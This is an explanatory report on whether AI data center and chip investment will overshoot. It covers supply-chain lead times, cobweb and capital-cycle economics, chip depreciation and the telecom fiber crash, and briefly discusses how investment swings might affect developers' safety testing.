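# Boom and Bust in AI Compute Investment and Its Effects on AI Safety

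## What AI computing capacity is and how it gets built

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it sits in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips, and a few technology companies are building these centers very fast. Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* puts the combined capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $68 billion in 2018 and $212 billion in 2024. Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle* reports that those three companies and Meta signaled hundreds of billions of dollars of data center investment for 2026. Some earlier infrastructure booms, such as the rush to lay telecom fiber in the late 1990s, left far more capacity than anyone wanted and ended in a crash.

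Either a continued boom or a collapse in AI investment could make AI safer or more dangerous. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. A collapse might slow the development of the most capable systems and give that effort more time. It might also leave developers short of money, and they may then cut testing before they cut products. A boom pays for both safety researchers and the systems that worry them. The effect on safety depends partly on how soon a change in investment changes the supply of compute, which depends on physical constraints such as how many years an electrical transformer takes to arrive.

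### From chip factory to AI developer

AI computing capacity starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and Asian firms make most of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, three economists at the Bank of Italy. The most important manufacturer is TSMC of Taiwan. An existing factory takes months to fill an order. The investor newsletter LongYield reported a backlog of 3.6 million units for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in *The AI compute backlog is deeper* (2026). The newsletter's numbers deserve caution, though Alderson gives similar delivery times.

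Once the existing factories are full, increasing chip output further takes years because it requires a new factory. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and more time to reach full production, so he expected supply to stay very tight. For example, TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by April 2026 but did not plan volume production there until the second half of 2027.

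The chip needs fast memory right beside it. Three companies make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and one of them, the American firm Micron, had allocated its whole 2026 supply before the end of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). HBM also takes more than three times as much factory capacity per bit as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, so each extra bit of HBM displaces several bits of DRAM. Only new factories can greatly ease the shortage, and Micron attributes their slow pace to long construction times, a lack of skilled tradespeople, permits and energy supply. The company warned that meaningful new supply might not begin to arrive until 2028 (Liang, 2026, *Micron*). Some factories may start later, since Micron will not move equipment into a new one in Hiroshima until the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President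 Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*.

Packaging joins processor and memory into one module. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, had become so scarce by July 2026 that Wei said the shortage was holding back his customers' growth and welcomed rival suppliers (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Packaging lines are quicker to add than chip factories. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relayed market talk of a large expansion within about a year, but equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up the orders. The shortage continued into September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

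Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the modules in racks, and optical parts link the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The racks need a building with heavy cooling. Linesight's *Supply chain* describes waits for mechanical equipment in the US and Canada as long but stable. Electricity is a harder problem. About 12 gigawatts of US data center capacity were due to open in 2026, but builders were working on only around a third of it, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*. Electrical equipment may make up less than a tenth of a project's cost, yet one missing transformer can delay the rest of the project. Companies that would rather generate their own power also face a long wait, because GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have sold all the turbines they can make through 2029, according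 to Tunguz's *The AI Cost Stack*.

Finally, the owner of the data center rents the chips to an AI developer, either by the hour at a published price or through a negotiated contract in which the developer promises a minimum spend.

| Step | Wait, on the latest 2025–26 figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to ramp up production | TSMC |
| Chips from existing factories | 36–52 weeks for Nvidia's Blackwell | LongYield |
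| New memory supply | Little before 2028 | Liang |
| Packaging equipment | At least 7–9 months | Chen |
| Optical parts for server networks | 36–56 weeks, up from 12–16 | Supply Chain Connect |
| Data center building | 2–3 years | Alderson |
| Cooling and other mechanical equipment | 26–40 weeks | Linesight |
| Large transformers for the power connection | Up to 5 years, against 24–30 months before 2020 | Digital Watch |
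| Cloud contract | None by the hour if chips are free; large contracts need negotiation | Carpinelli and colleagues |

Securing power takes the longest, and building a new chip factory takes almost as long. The total wait is shorter than the sum of the steps because companies work on them in parallel. A builder can order transformers years before it orders chips, so the slowest step may not be the one that holds up a project. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he had asked a cloud company whether it would have enough electricity. The company replied that it had started work on power five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. This is one unnamed customer's view, relayed by its chip supplier, and the US projects that have not broken ground suggest that other builders planned less well. Still, it is consistent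 with the shortages of memory and packaging. In 2026, a lack of chips and memory is holding back the companies that secured power early, while latecomers are still waiting for power.

Lead times can also shrink a little under pressure. In October 2026, TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, where it already makes chips, and aimed for volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later, according to the Chinese news report *台积电法说会* (张). Either TSMC builds faster on a familiar site or it had begun work before the announcement.

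A company that commits money in 2026 is therefore guessing at demand in 2028 or 2030. Wei admitted in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because TSMC was about to invest more than $50 billion in a year. By July he trusted the trend but would not rule out a dip before 2030. He also discounted his customers' forecasts. Each is honest and ambitious, he said, but "all the truth together is not a truth", since the customers cannot all win the same market. TSMC therefore checks how far along its customers' data centers are, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

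### Who builds, who rents and who lends

The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, meaning the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of the world cloud market, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Meta builds on a similar scale, mainly for its own products. Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them.

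Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of them, such as Google, own their data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their compute from cloud companies, which makes them far more exposed to changes in the price and availability of chips they don't own.

Banks and bond investors supply much of the money that the builders do not earn themselves. Alderson points out that if lenders pull back, companies like Microsoft and Google can rely on large profits from other businesses, while a company that only runs data centers cannot. The financial obligations among these companies are complicated because suppliers and cloud companies also invest in their customers. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and sell it compute.

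### What developers do with compute

An AI developer uses training compute to produce the models it releases, experimental compute for research, and inference compute to answer users. The research includes trying new methods on small models, testing ideas, most of which fail, and probing finished models for faults. All three uses can run on largely the same chips, so a developer can move chips between them as its needs change.

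Developers rarely publish how they split their compute between inference, experiments and training, and Carpinelli and colleagues call this part of the industry "particularly opaque". Suppose that a developer rents 100,000 chips and uses 50,000 for inference, 35,000 for experiments and 15,000 to train its next model. If its users' demand grows by a fifth, it needs 10,000 more chips for inference. It can rent them when chips are plentiful, but if there are none to rent, it must either turn paying users away or take 10,000 chips from experiments and training, which would lose a fifth of their compute. Much safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, uses the chips set aside for experiments, so in a shortage it competes for compute with both inference and the training of the next model.

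### Glut, shortage and investment bust

"The AI bubble bursting" could mean any of several events, which have different effects.

A shortage exists when users want more compute than is available at the going price. Sellers then raise prices or ration supply. In 2026, TSMC considered charging 20% more for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and Micron's customers were getting only about half of the DRAM they asked for, as EconoTimes reported in November. The Micron figure probably overstates the shortage somewhat, because buyers who expect to get half of an order have good reason to double it.

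A glut is the opposite case, in which there is more capacity on offer than users will take at a price that covers what it cost to build. The usual measure of price is the GPU-hour rent, the cost of using one AI chip for one hour. Suppose an owner needs $2 an hour over the life of a chip to recover the investment, but can find enough customers only at $1.20. The owner will still accept $1.20 as long as it covers electricity and upkeep, because the money for the chip is already spent. Users benefit from the lower price, but the owner may struggle to repay its lenders. There can be a glut even when every chip is in use.

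An investment bust is a sharp fall in the money available for new capacity. It may result from a glut, but it can also happen during a shortage, for instance if rising interest rates cause lenders to withdraw. In that case compute stays scarce, and may become scarcer over the following years because companies are building too little of it.

Falling share prices are a separate matter because they reflect what investors expect, often years ahead. In July 2026, while memory was still scarce, a long rally in memory-chip shares stalled because investors feared that new factories would produce a glut by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). On October 15, shares in Samsung, SK Hynix and other Asian chip companies dropped sharply amid worries about interest rates and about whether AI companies could pay for their plans. The same day, TSMC said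 that it saw no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, in Korean). It raised its sales forecast and left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

| Episode | Share prices | Investment in new capacity | Physical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
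| AI chips, July 2026 | Memory-chip rally stalled | Rose: TSMC lifted its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion | Shortage |
| AI chips, October 15, 2026 | Asian chip shares fell sharply | Steady: TSMC kept its budget at $60–64 billion | Shortage, with a tighter 2027 expected |
| Telecom networks, early 2000s | Crashed | Dried up as debt markets froze | Glut |

TSMC's budget is an imperfect gauge of funding because it shows only what one very profitable supplier plans to spend. If a neocloud could no longer borrow, that might take a while to affect the budget. But the two episodes of 2026 are enough to show that a bad day on the stock market doesn't necessarily mean there is a glut. In the telecom crash, the measures in all three columns fell together, which may be why people expect them to.

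### Two links from investment to safety

Investment could change how fast the most capable AI models improve. More compute allows larger training runs and more experiments, and faster progress leaves less time to find out how a new model might fail or how people might misuse it. The effect may not be large, because developers also make progress by finding better methods, and some of the extra compute could go to safety research.

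Investment could also change how careful developers are at any given speed. Much of the worry is about race pressure, the incentive to spend less time or money on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. A developer that wants two more months to test a model may release it now if it believes a competitor is about to launch. Plentiful funding might ease this pressure, since a rich company can afford a delay, or make it worse by keeping more rivals in the race. A bust might drive some of those rivals out, but it might equally push the survivors to release early because they need the revenue.

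The two links can have opposite effects on safety. If a bust delayed the next generation of models by a year, but developers had half as many safety staff during that year, the extra time might do very little for safety.

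## Why investment in slow-to-build capacity overshoots

A cloud company that orders data centers in 2026 for customers in 2028 is in much the same position as a farmer deciding how many pigs to breed. The farmer knows today's price of pork but will sell at next year's, alongside every other farmer who saw the same price and bred more pigs. In the 1920s, Mordecai Ezekiel in the United States and Arthur Hanau in Germany noticed that pig prices rose and fell in cycles, and economists have disagreed about the cause ever since. If the cycles come from producers' mistakes, producers might learn to avoid them. But if the delay between deciding and selling is enough to cause cycles, the AI industry will struggle to avoid them because its delays last years.

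### The cobweb model

Ezekiel's *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938) gives the classic account. In the cobweb model, producers choose their output one period before they sell it, and they expect the last price to continue. They then sell everything they have made at whatever price buyers will pay.

Suppose that buyers want Q = 100 − 10P units at a price of P, and that producers supply Q = 10 + 8 × last period's price. The market balances at a price of 5, where 50 units are sold. Suppose a bad harvest then pushes the price up to 6. Producers plan for 6 and bring 58 units to market the next period, which buyers will take only at 4.20. Producers cut back to 43.6 units, and the price rises to 5.64. It then falls to 4.49, and each swing is smaller than the one before.

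If producers respond more strongly to price, the swings grow. Suppliers who produce Q = −10 + 12 × last period's price still balance the market at a price of 5, but a first price of 6 now leads them to supply 62 units.

| Period | Price when supply is 10 + 8 × last price | Price when supply is −10 + 12 × last price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.20 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 5.64 | 6.44 |
| 3 | 4.49 | 3.27 |
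| 4 | 5.41 | 7.07 |

In the right-hand column, producers bring more than 100 units to market by the ninth period, which is more than buyers would take even for free.

The general rule is short. Say that buyers cut their purchases by b units for each extra dollar of price, and producers add d units. Then the gap between the price and its balance point P\* changes each period as follows:

P(t) − P\* = −(d/b) × (P(t−1) − P\*)

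The minus sign makes the price alternate between above and below the balance point. With d/b at 0.8, each gap between the price and the balance point is a fifth smaller than the last, and with d/b at 1.2 it is a fifth larger. Prices therefore settle only if d is smaller than b, that is, if producers respond to price less strongly than buyers do. On a chart of supply and demand, the path of prices and quantities winds around the balance point like a spider's web.

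### Can producers learn?

Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler objected in 1935 that pig farmers are not this shortsighted, because they look at the prices of several years, which smooths their decisions. In *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena* (1958), Marc Nerlove built a similar idea into the model by having producers move their forecast only part of the way toward the latest price.

That small change can stabilize the unstable market. Suppose its producers first expect a price of 6 and then correct half of each error. They supply 62 units and get 3.80, so next time they expect 4.90. They then supply 48.8 units and get 5.12, so they expect 5.01 and get 4.99. With half of each error corrected, the market becomes unstable only if producers respond to price more than three times as strongly as buyers do.

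John Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961) contains a deeper objection, which is that a farmer who anticipates the cycle can profit by breeding pigs while everyone else is cutting back. If enough farmers do so, the cycle disappears. Producers who use all available information, including how other producers will react, would forecast a price of 5 and supply 50 units, and only surprises would move the price.

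Laboratory evidence supports Muth more than Ezekiel. In 1989, C. P. Wellford ran twelve experimental markets, each with five participants, over thirty periods. Even in markets where Ezekiel's theory predicted ever-wider price swings, prices moved toward equilibrium, though they fluctuated more along the way than in the stable markets.

These objections rule out the endless, regular cycle, but the delay can still make prices fall further. Suppose the stable market is at its balance point, and demand drops to 90 − 10P after producers have committed to 50 units. The price falls to 4.00. If producers could have adjusted at once, it would have fallen only to 4.44, so the delay nearly doubles the drop even though nobody made a foolish forecast. When assets are long-lived, the effects of one shock can also last for several years. Sherwin Rosen, Kevin Murphy and José Scheinkman showed in *Cattle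 Cycles* (1994) that herds would grow and shrink for years even if ranchers had perfectly rational expectations, because cattle take so long to breed and raise.

Muth's producers also need to know their market well. Pig farmers can learn from decades of prices, but the market for AI compute is only a few years old. Even forward prices, the rents traders agree on today for a later period, failed to predict chip rents in 2026.

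### The capital cycle

Professional investors have their own version of this theory, with more attention to the people who make the decisions. The investment firm Marathon Asset Management calls it the capital cycle, and *Capital Returns* (Chancellor, 2016) collects the firm's reports on it. High returns draw capital into an industry. The new capacity eventually pushes returns below the cost of capital, so investors leave, companies merge or close, and returns recover.

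Chancellor illustrates the cycle with an invented manufacturer called Macro Industries. Its profits are good and its managers expect strong growth in poorer countries, so they decide to raise capacity by 50% over three years. A bank arranges a sale of new shares to pay for this, and the share price rises on the news. Five years later the new plant is late and over budget. Macro's established rivals have expanded too, cheaper producers have entered the market, and China, once the largest customer, has become a net exporter. Macro's shares have fallen 46% in a year and the chief executive has resigned.

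Investment can overshoot even when the people involved are intelligent. Executives' pay often depends on the company's earnings or market value, which encourages them to expand, and they can easily mistake a good market for their own skill. Investment bankers earn fees by raising money during the boom and by arranging mergers during the bust. Analysts assume current trends will continue. Better forecasting would not remove the problem, because some of these people gain from the expansion whether or not it pays off.

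Shipping is one of Chancellor's real-world examples. Between 2001 and 2007, daily rates for Panamax ships, which are sized to fit the Panama Canal, rose tenfold as China's trade grew. New ships took up to three years to arrive. By Chancellor's figures, the world fleet of dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as grain and ore, doubled between 2004 and 2009. So many of the new ships arrived after the best years had ended.

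Chancellor admits that he chose the reports partly because they had aged well, and that he could have filled a far larger book with bad ones. The cases therefore illustrate how a capital cycle works, but they are not evidence of how often one happens.

The investment firm GMO ran a broader test. *Sink or Swim* (2026) updated an academic study by Salman Arif and Charles Lee, using a measure of investment that includes research spending and inventories as well as buildings and machines. Among non-financial companies in the S&P 500 since 1985, high investment tended to come before low stock returns. The same was true in 20 of 23 developed markets. The exceptions were Japan, New Zealand and the Netherlands.

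This is consistent with overbuilding, but it could also happen without anyone making a mistake. When investors accept lower returns, capital is cheap and companies sensibly invest more, so low returns would follow high investment. The figures also cover whole stock markets, so they are weak evidence about capacity in any one industry. And GMO had a financial interest in the argument, since one of its funds was betting against American technology shares at the time.

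### Forgetting that rivals will build too

Greenwood and Hanson looked for the mistake itself in dry bulk shipping, where the records are unusually good (*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, 2015). Owners rent ships out at known rates and often sell them secondhand, so a researcher can calculate what an investor would have earned by buying a used ship, operating it and selling it later.

When earnings were high, owners paid more for used ships and ordered more new ones, and returns on ships then tended to be low. Greenwood and Hanson argue that this happens because owners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does and partly overlook the ships that their competitors will order in response. They estimate that modest errors of this kind are enough to cause dramatic swings in prices and investment.

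A variation on the earlier market shows how the errors add up. Suppose capacity costs 5 per unit, the industry has 50 units, and demand rises to 120 − 10P. The price jumps to 7. The industry should add 20 units, which would bring the price back to 5. But suppose each company expects the industry to build only 80% of what it will actually build. Companies keep ordering until they expect 20 new units, but by then they have ordered 25. The price falls to 4.50, below cost. If half of the rise in demand also turns out to be temporary, the price falls to 3.50. The excess capacity can persist because ships last for decades.

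British railway investors made a similar mistake on a large scale in the 1840s. In his part of Grantham's *Valuing AI* (GMO, 2026), Chancellor writes that the first railways had earned monopoly profits and attracted hundreds of imitators. One observer at the time calculated that rail traffic would have to grow at least fivefold in five years for the newly authorized lines to earn the returns their investors expected. Each line might have looked reasonable on its own, but investors ended up with three between Leeds and Manchester. Railway shares lost more than 65% of their value in the second half of the decade.

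There are signs of the same problem in AI, and signs that some people have noticed it. TSMC's chairman, for example, discounts his customers' forecasts. Shipping has so many owners that each can easily lose track of the others. Rivals' plans are easier to follow in AI, because a handful of hyperscalers account for much of the investment and announce their budgets publicly, but a company may know those plans and still decide to build.

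### Why careful companies may still build too much

Construction delays can hold back a boom while raising the value of existing capacity. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, modeled how owners enter and leave the shipping market, using secondhand sales to estimate what ships were worth. Shipyards take longer to deliver when they have more orders. She found that ship prices would be lower if the delay stayed constant, and lower still if there were no delay. But without delays, owners would invest more, and their investment would be more volatile. AI builders face similar queues for transformers and chips.

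Companies may build early because they fear a competitor will build first. *The Strategic Exercise of Options* (Grenadier, 1996) models this with property developers. Suppose two landlords own similar old buildings, and either could put up a better one. Waiting lets a landlord see whether demand holds up, but whoever builds first can take the other's tenants. Each landlord therefore has a reason to move early, and one project can set off another. In the model, developers responding sensibly to each other may start a building boom even while demand and property values are falling.

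The pressure is stronger if the winner might take the whole market. Suppose two cloud companies each earn $40 billion when neither expands. Expanding costs $30 billion, and a company that expands alone captures the entire market, worth $100 billion, for a profit of $70 billion. If both expand, they split the market and each earns $20 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by expanding whatever its rival does, yet when both expand, each earns half of what it would have earned if neither had.

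Chancellor thinks the hyperscalers are caught in one. In a podcast interview, excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, he argued that a company that stays out of a boom risks leaving a rival with a monopoly, so joining in is not necessarily irrational even if investors as a whole lose by it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has reasoned similarly, saying that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over ..." (quoted by Chancellor in Grantham's *Valuing AI*).

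If five companies have equal chances of capturing a winner-take-all market worth $1 trillion, each could justify spending up to $200 billion, and together they could spend the full $1 trillion. The four losers could still rent their data centers to other companies, which would move that capacity onto the rental market. This fallback makes the original investment less risky and so encourages companies to build more.

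An early monopoly could prevent overbuilding. The only possible exception Chancellor gives to the usual pattern is the telephone, where the Bell company gained a monopoly early. AI does not appear to be following that path so far, and he points to DeepSeek, other Chinese developers and the venture capital going into the field as reasons to expect more competition. Some large companies can also stay out without stopping the others from investing. His interviewer noted that Apple had largely done so while the hyperscalers kept raising their spending.

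GMO reports two arguments that this boom will turn out better. The hyperscalers may have to invest to stay relevant, and their existing profits can pay for much of that investment. The need to stay relevant explains why each company builds, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is no reason to think that customers will fill all the data centers. The profits matter more for what happens afterwards, because companies that do not depend on lenders may keep building for longer.

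### An overvaluation that leaves something behind

Overbuilding can still leave an economy better equipped. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) argues that a temporary overvaluation of AI companies could permanently affect how much AI capital there is.

Tobin's q is the market value of a piece of capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If a data center costs $10 billion to build and investors value it at $12 billion, q is 1.2, and it pays to build another. High share prices therefore lead companies to build more.

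AI then changes who earns the economy's income. Data centers take over tasks that workers used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger part of it. Those savings eventually lower interest rates, which makes a bigger stock of capital affordable. The economy comes to rest wherever the return on capital matches the cost of holding it:

r(K) = q̄ × [δ + ρ / (1 + θq̄K)]

Here r(K) is what one more unit of capital earns when the economy already has K units. q̄ is the value of q at which investment exactly replaces the capital that wears out, and δ is the share that wears out each year. ρ measures how impatient the owners of capital are, and θ how strongly they want to hold wealth. As K grows, the last term shrinks, so the cost of holding capital falls. Over a certain range of K, r(K) stays flat instead of falling, because AI does the work that the additional machines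 need. The equation can then have a low solution, a high solution and a threshold between them.

If investors price everything correctly, the economy never leaves the low solution. It moves to the high one only if investors expect too much for a period and build accordingly, which also raises interest rates for a while. If the capital stock has passed the threshold by the time they correct their mistake, valuations fall but the economy continues to the high solution. Otherwise, the boom collapses. As Caballero writes in a summary of the argument, the optimism must therefore be strong enough and last long enough.

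The model shows that the idea is coherent, but it offers no way to tell whether the real economy has such a threshold or how close it is. Its figures are illustrative and not drawn from data. Caballero's explanation of the boom also changed between drafts. An earlier version described the high valuations as rational but fragile, because they lasted only while investors collectively believed in them. In the June 2026 version, the boom depends on investors being wrong for a time. Such different explanations of the same result are a reason to treat the details as tentative.

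In the high-capital economy, investment still has to replace whatever wears out. Victorian railways were useful for generations after their investors had lost their money. But if AI chips last six years, about a sixth of them need replacing every year, so the stock stays large only if somebody keeps paying for new ones.

### How long a surplus of chips would last

AI chips go out of date within a few years, and demand for compute has grown much faster than demand for pork or shipping. Both facts shorten a glut. Suppose that a glut leaves 30% surplus capacity, and that all building stops. If demand grows at a yearly rate of g, the surplus disappears after t years, where:

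t = ln 1.3 / ln(1 + g)

When demand doubles every year, this takes about 4.5 months. When it grows by 10% a year, it takes about 2.8 years.

But building continues after companies stop ordering. If projects already under way first add another 30% to capacity, both waits double, to about nine months and five and a half years.

Rapid growth also makes forecasting errors larger. Builders who all expect demand to double every year will plan for four times today's demand in two years. If demand grows by 50% a year instead, it reaches only 2.25 times today's level, and they have 78% too much capacity. In a slower industry, builders who expected 20% annual growth and got 10% would have only 19% too much after two years. A glut can therefore appear while AI demand is still growing quickly. A surplus is most likely to appear when growth slows, and slower growth also makes it take longer to absorb.

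If demand stops growing, the surplus shrinks only as chips retire. How long that takes depends on the chips' ages as well as their lifespan. The table compares three cases for the same 30% surplus. In the last column, the stock of chips had doubled every year before building stopped, so most of the chips are new.

| Yearly growth in demand | No chips retire | Chips last six years, ages evenly spread | Chips last six years, most are new |
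|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 months | 3.6 months | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| None | Never | 17 months | 4 years |

The last column is the realistic one after a boom. Few of the chips are near the end of their lives when building stops, so fast wear-out reduces excess capacity less than it might seem to.

The six-year lifespan is in doubt. Chancellor notes in Grantham's *Valuing AI* that between 2020 and 2025 Google and Microsoft lengthened the life they assume for servers and AI chips from three years to six, and Meta from three to five and a half. This raises reported profits by spreading the cost over more years. He suspects that progress in chip design is actually shortening the chips' useful lives. If chips last only three years, a surplus after a stall would clear in about 17 months instead of four years, which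 would help investment recover sooner but hurt lenders who took the chips as collateral.

Owners would cut rents until users took up the extra capacity, rather than leave chips idle all that time. The glut would continue even with every chip in use. If each 1% cut in rent raised use by 1%, rents would have to fall by about 23% to fill every chip. If each cut raised use by only 0.5%, the fall would have to be about 41%.

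Builders could also cut back too far. With demand doubling every year, the 30% surplus would last 4.5 months after a complete halt, but new chips can take most of a year to arrive. Companies that delayed their orders until the surplus was gone would be short of chips for months, and rising rents would tempt them to order too many again. The shortage could be worse after a long stall, because chipmakers would have had years to cancel new factories and could not build them quickly once demand returned.

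## What happened after earlier overbuilding of telecom networks and memory chips

Telecom carriers built far too much network capacity in the late 1990s, and memory chip makers have gone through repeated gluts since the 1970s. Both industries cut investment sharply afterwards, and a few large companies came to dominate each. Internet traffic grew almost as fast during the telecom crash as before it, but telecom companies cut their long-term research. Memory became very cheap in 2008 and much more expensive in 2009.

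### Why telecom carriers built so much

For most of the twentieth century, running a telephone network was a steady business. AT&T accounted for more than 80% of American network activity until its breakup in 1984. *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that the number of telephone lines had grown every year for over a century, except for three years of the Great Depression.

Engineers then learned to send dozens of signals down one glass fiber, each on its own wavelength of light. At about the same time, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged new companies to compete with the local telephone monopolies. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, traces the boom to this combination and dates it from 1997. It also notes that forecasts of the industry's future proved highly inaccurate.

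Long-distance carriers raised their capital spending by 29% a year between 1996 and 2001. Noam attributes the rush to the fact that networks are expensive to build but very cheap to use. The largest carrier can spread its fixed costs over the most customers, so every carrier wanted to be the largest. Stock analysts encouraged the carriers by measuring their progress in miles of fiber.

Many people in the industry held a particularly damaging belief, that internet traffic was doubling every three months or, in another version, every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that simple arithmetic ruled this out. Doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold in a year. At the end of 1994, the main long-distance links of the American internet carried about 15 terabytes a month. Six years of growth at that rate would have multiplied this traffic by almost 17 million, enough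 to send 1.5 million bits per second to each of 500 million users, day and night. Most users had modems that handled at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

Traffic did grow that fast in 1995 and 1996, but growth then slowed to roughly a doubling every year. Odlyzko's *Bytes and bits* (2002) estimates monthly traffic at 16 terabytes in December 1994, 1,500 in December 1996, and between 40,000 and 70,000 in December 2001.

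The false claim may have begun as a narrower one. Odlyzko (2010) explained in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, that executives at UUNet, the internet business of the carrier WorldCom, had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. But in the same discussion, he pointed out that a 1998 US Commerce Department paper gave the 100-day figure as UUNet's estimate for internet traffic in general. One company's capacity can grow much faster than the market if it takes customers from rivals or builds ahead of demand.

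Within a year, a carrier that built for sixteenfold growth when traffic only doubled would have eight times the capacity it needed. Nobody could build that fast, but the claim that traffic was growing sixteenfold a year made it easier to raise money. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the carrier Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that American fiber supply could not keep up with demand.

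### Loans from equipment suppliers

Telecom companies worldwide ran up more than $1 trillion in debt. Some of the money came from their equipment suppliers, which lent them money to buy their products, a practice called vendor financing. Lucent, AT&T's former equipment business, had committed $7.2 billion to such loans by March 2000, or about 19% of its sales in the previous financial year, according to the magazine CFO.

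This lending raised sales during the boom, but when a customer failed, the supplier lost both the loan and future orders. Winstar, a broadband company with a $2 billion credit line from Lucent, went bankrupt in April 2001, according to Euromoney's *Vendor finance*. Nortel, another supplier, extended $150 million in credit to NETtel Communications. When NETtel failed, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. If NETtel had drawn all its credit, Nortel would have lost at least 86% of it, even with first claim on the proceeds.

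### How much of the fiber was surplus

*Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (Deseret News, June 2001) reported that companies had laid 100 million miles of fiber in two years and that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. A year later, an economist at the FDIC, a US bank regulator, put the active share in the US at 2–5% (Gabriel, 2002, *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future*).

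These figures overstate the waste. Gabriel estimates that burying cable accounts for only about 5% of the cost of a working line. Most of the money goes into the equipment that sends light through it. A carrier that has to dig a trench anyway can save money by burying many more fibers than it needs and leaving them "dark", with no equipment attached, until traffic grows.

A more useful measure is the share of equipped capacity that carried traffic, which one analyst put at 5–15% for the American internet's main links, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). Not all of the unused capacity was surplus, because carriers could add capacity only in large steps and needed room for fast growth. Odlyzko (2003), in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way*, found that 10–15% utilization was normal for such links, compared with over 30% for the telephone network.

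Prices collapsed too. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in 2001. Overall, circuit prices fell by 50–70% a year between 1998 and 2003, but the cost of adding long-distance bandwidth was also falling by 54% a year. Carriers with the latest equipment could therefore have halved their prices every year even without a glut. But prices no longer covered what the existing networks had cost. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) cites *The Economist* for Odlyzko's estimate that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the US and another $50 billion elsewhere.

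The surplus was also concentrated in certain places. On the routes into Chicago, only 1.3% of potential capacity had working equipment, while the transatlantic cables were using 2.7 of a possible 12.3 terabits per second. If working capacity had doubled every year, the Atlantic cables would have filled up in a little over two years and the Chicago routes in about six. Meanwhile, fast local connections were scarce, and only a small fraction of American homes had broadband. AI could face a similar mismatch if chips were plentiful but too few buildings had enough electricity to run them.

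### Bankruptcies and new owners

Circuit prices had been falling fast for two years when investors began to withdraw in 2000. This quickly hurt equipment makers, as new orders for communications equipment fell from $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001. By Gabriel's figures, the telecom industry accounted for about a quarter of all corporate bond defaults by value in 2001. Global Crossing, Williams Communications and PSINet were among the companies that went bankrupt.

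American internet traffic kept growing during the telecom crash, doubling in 2001 and rising another 85% in 2002. But if traffic doubles while prices fall by 60%, revenue falls by a fifth, and a carrier with large debts may not survive. Rapid growth in AI use therefore would not by itself prevent a crash.

Some investors bought the assets for a tiny fraction of what they had cost. Backers had put around $6 billion into Iridium, a satellite telephone company, and private buyers bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to Caslon Analytics. An owner who has paid 0.4% of the original cost can make money at prices that bankrupted the builder. Capacity can therefore stay on the market after a bankruptcy, and the new owner may be able to charge even less.

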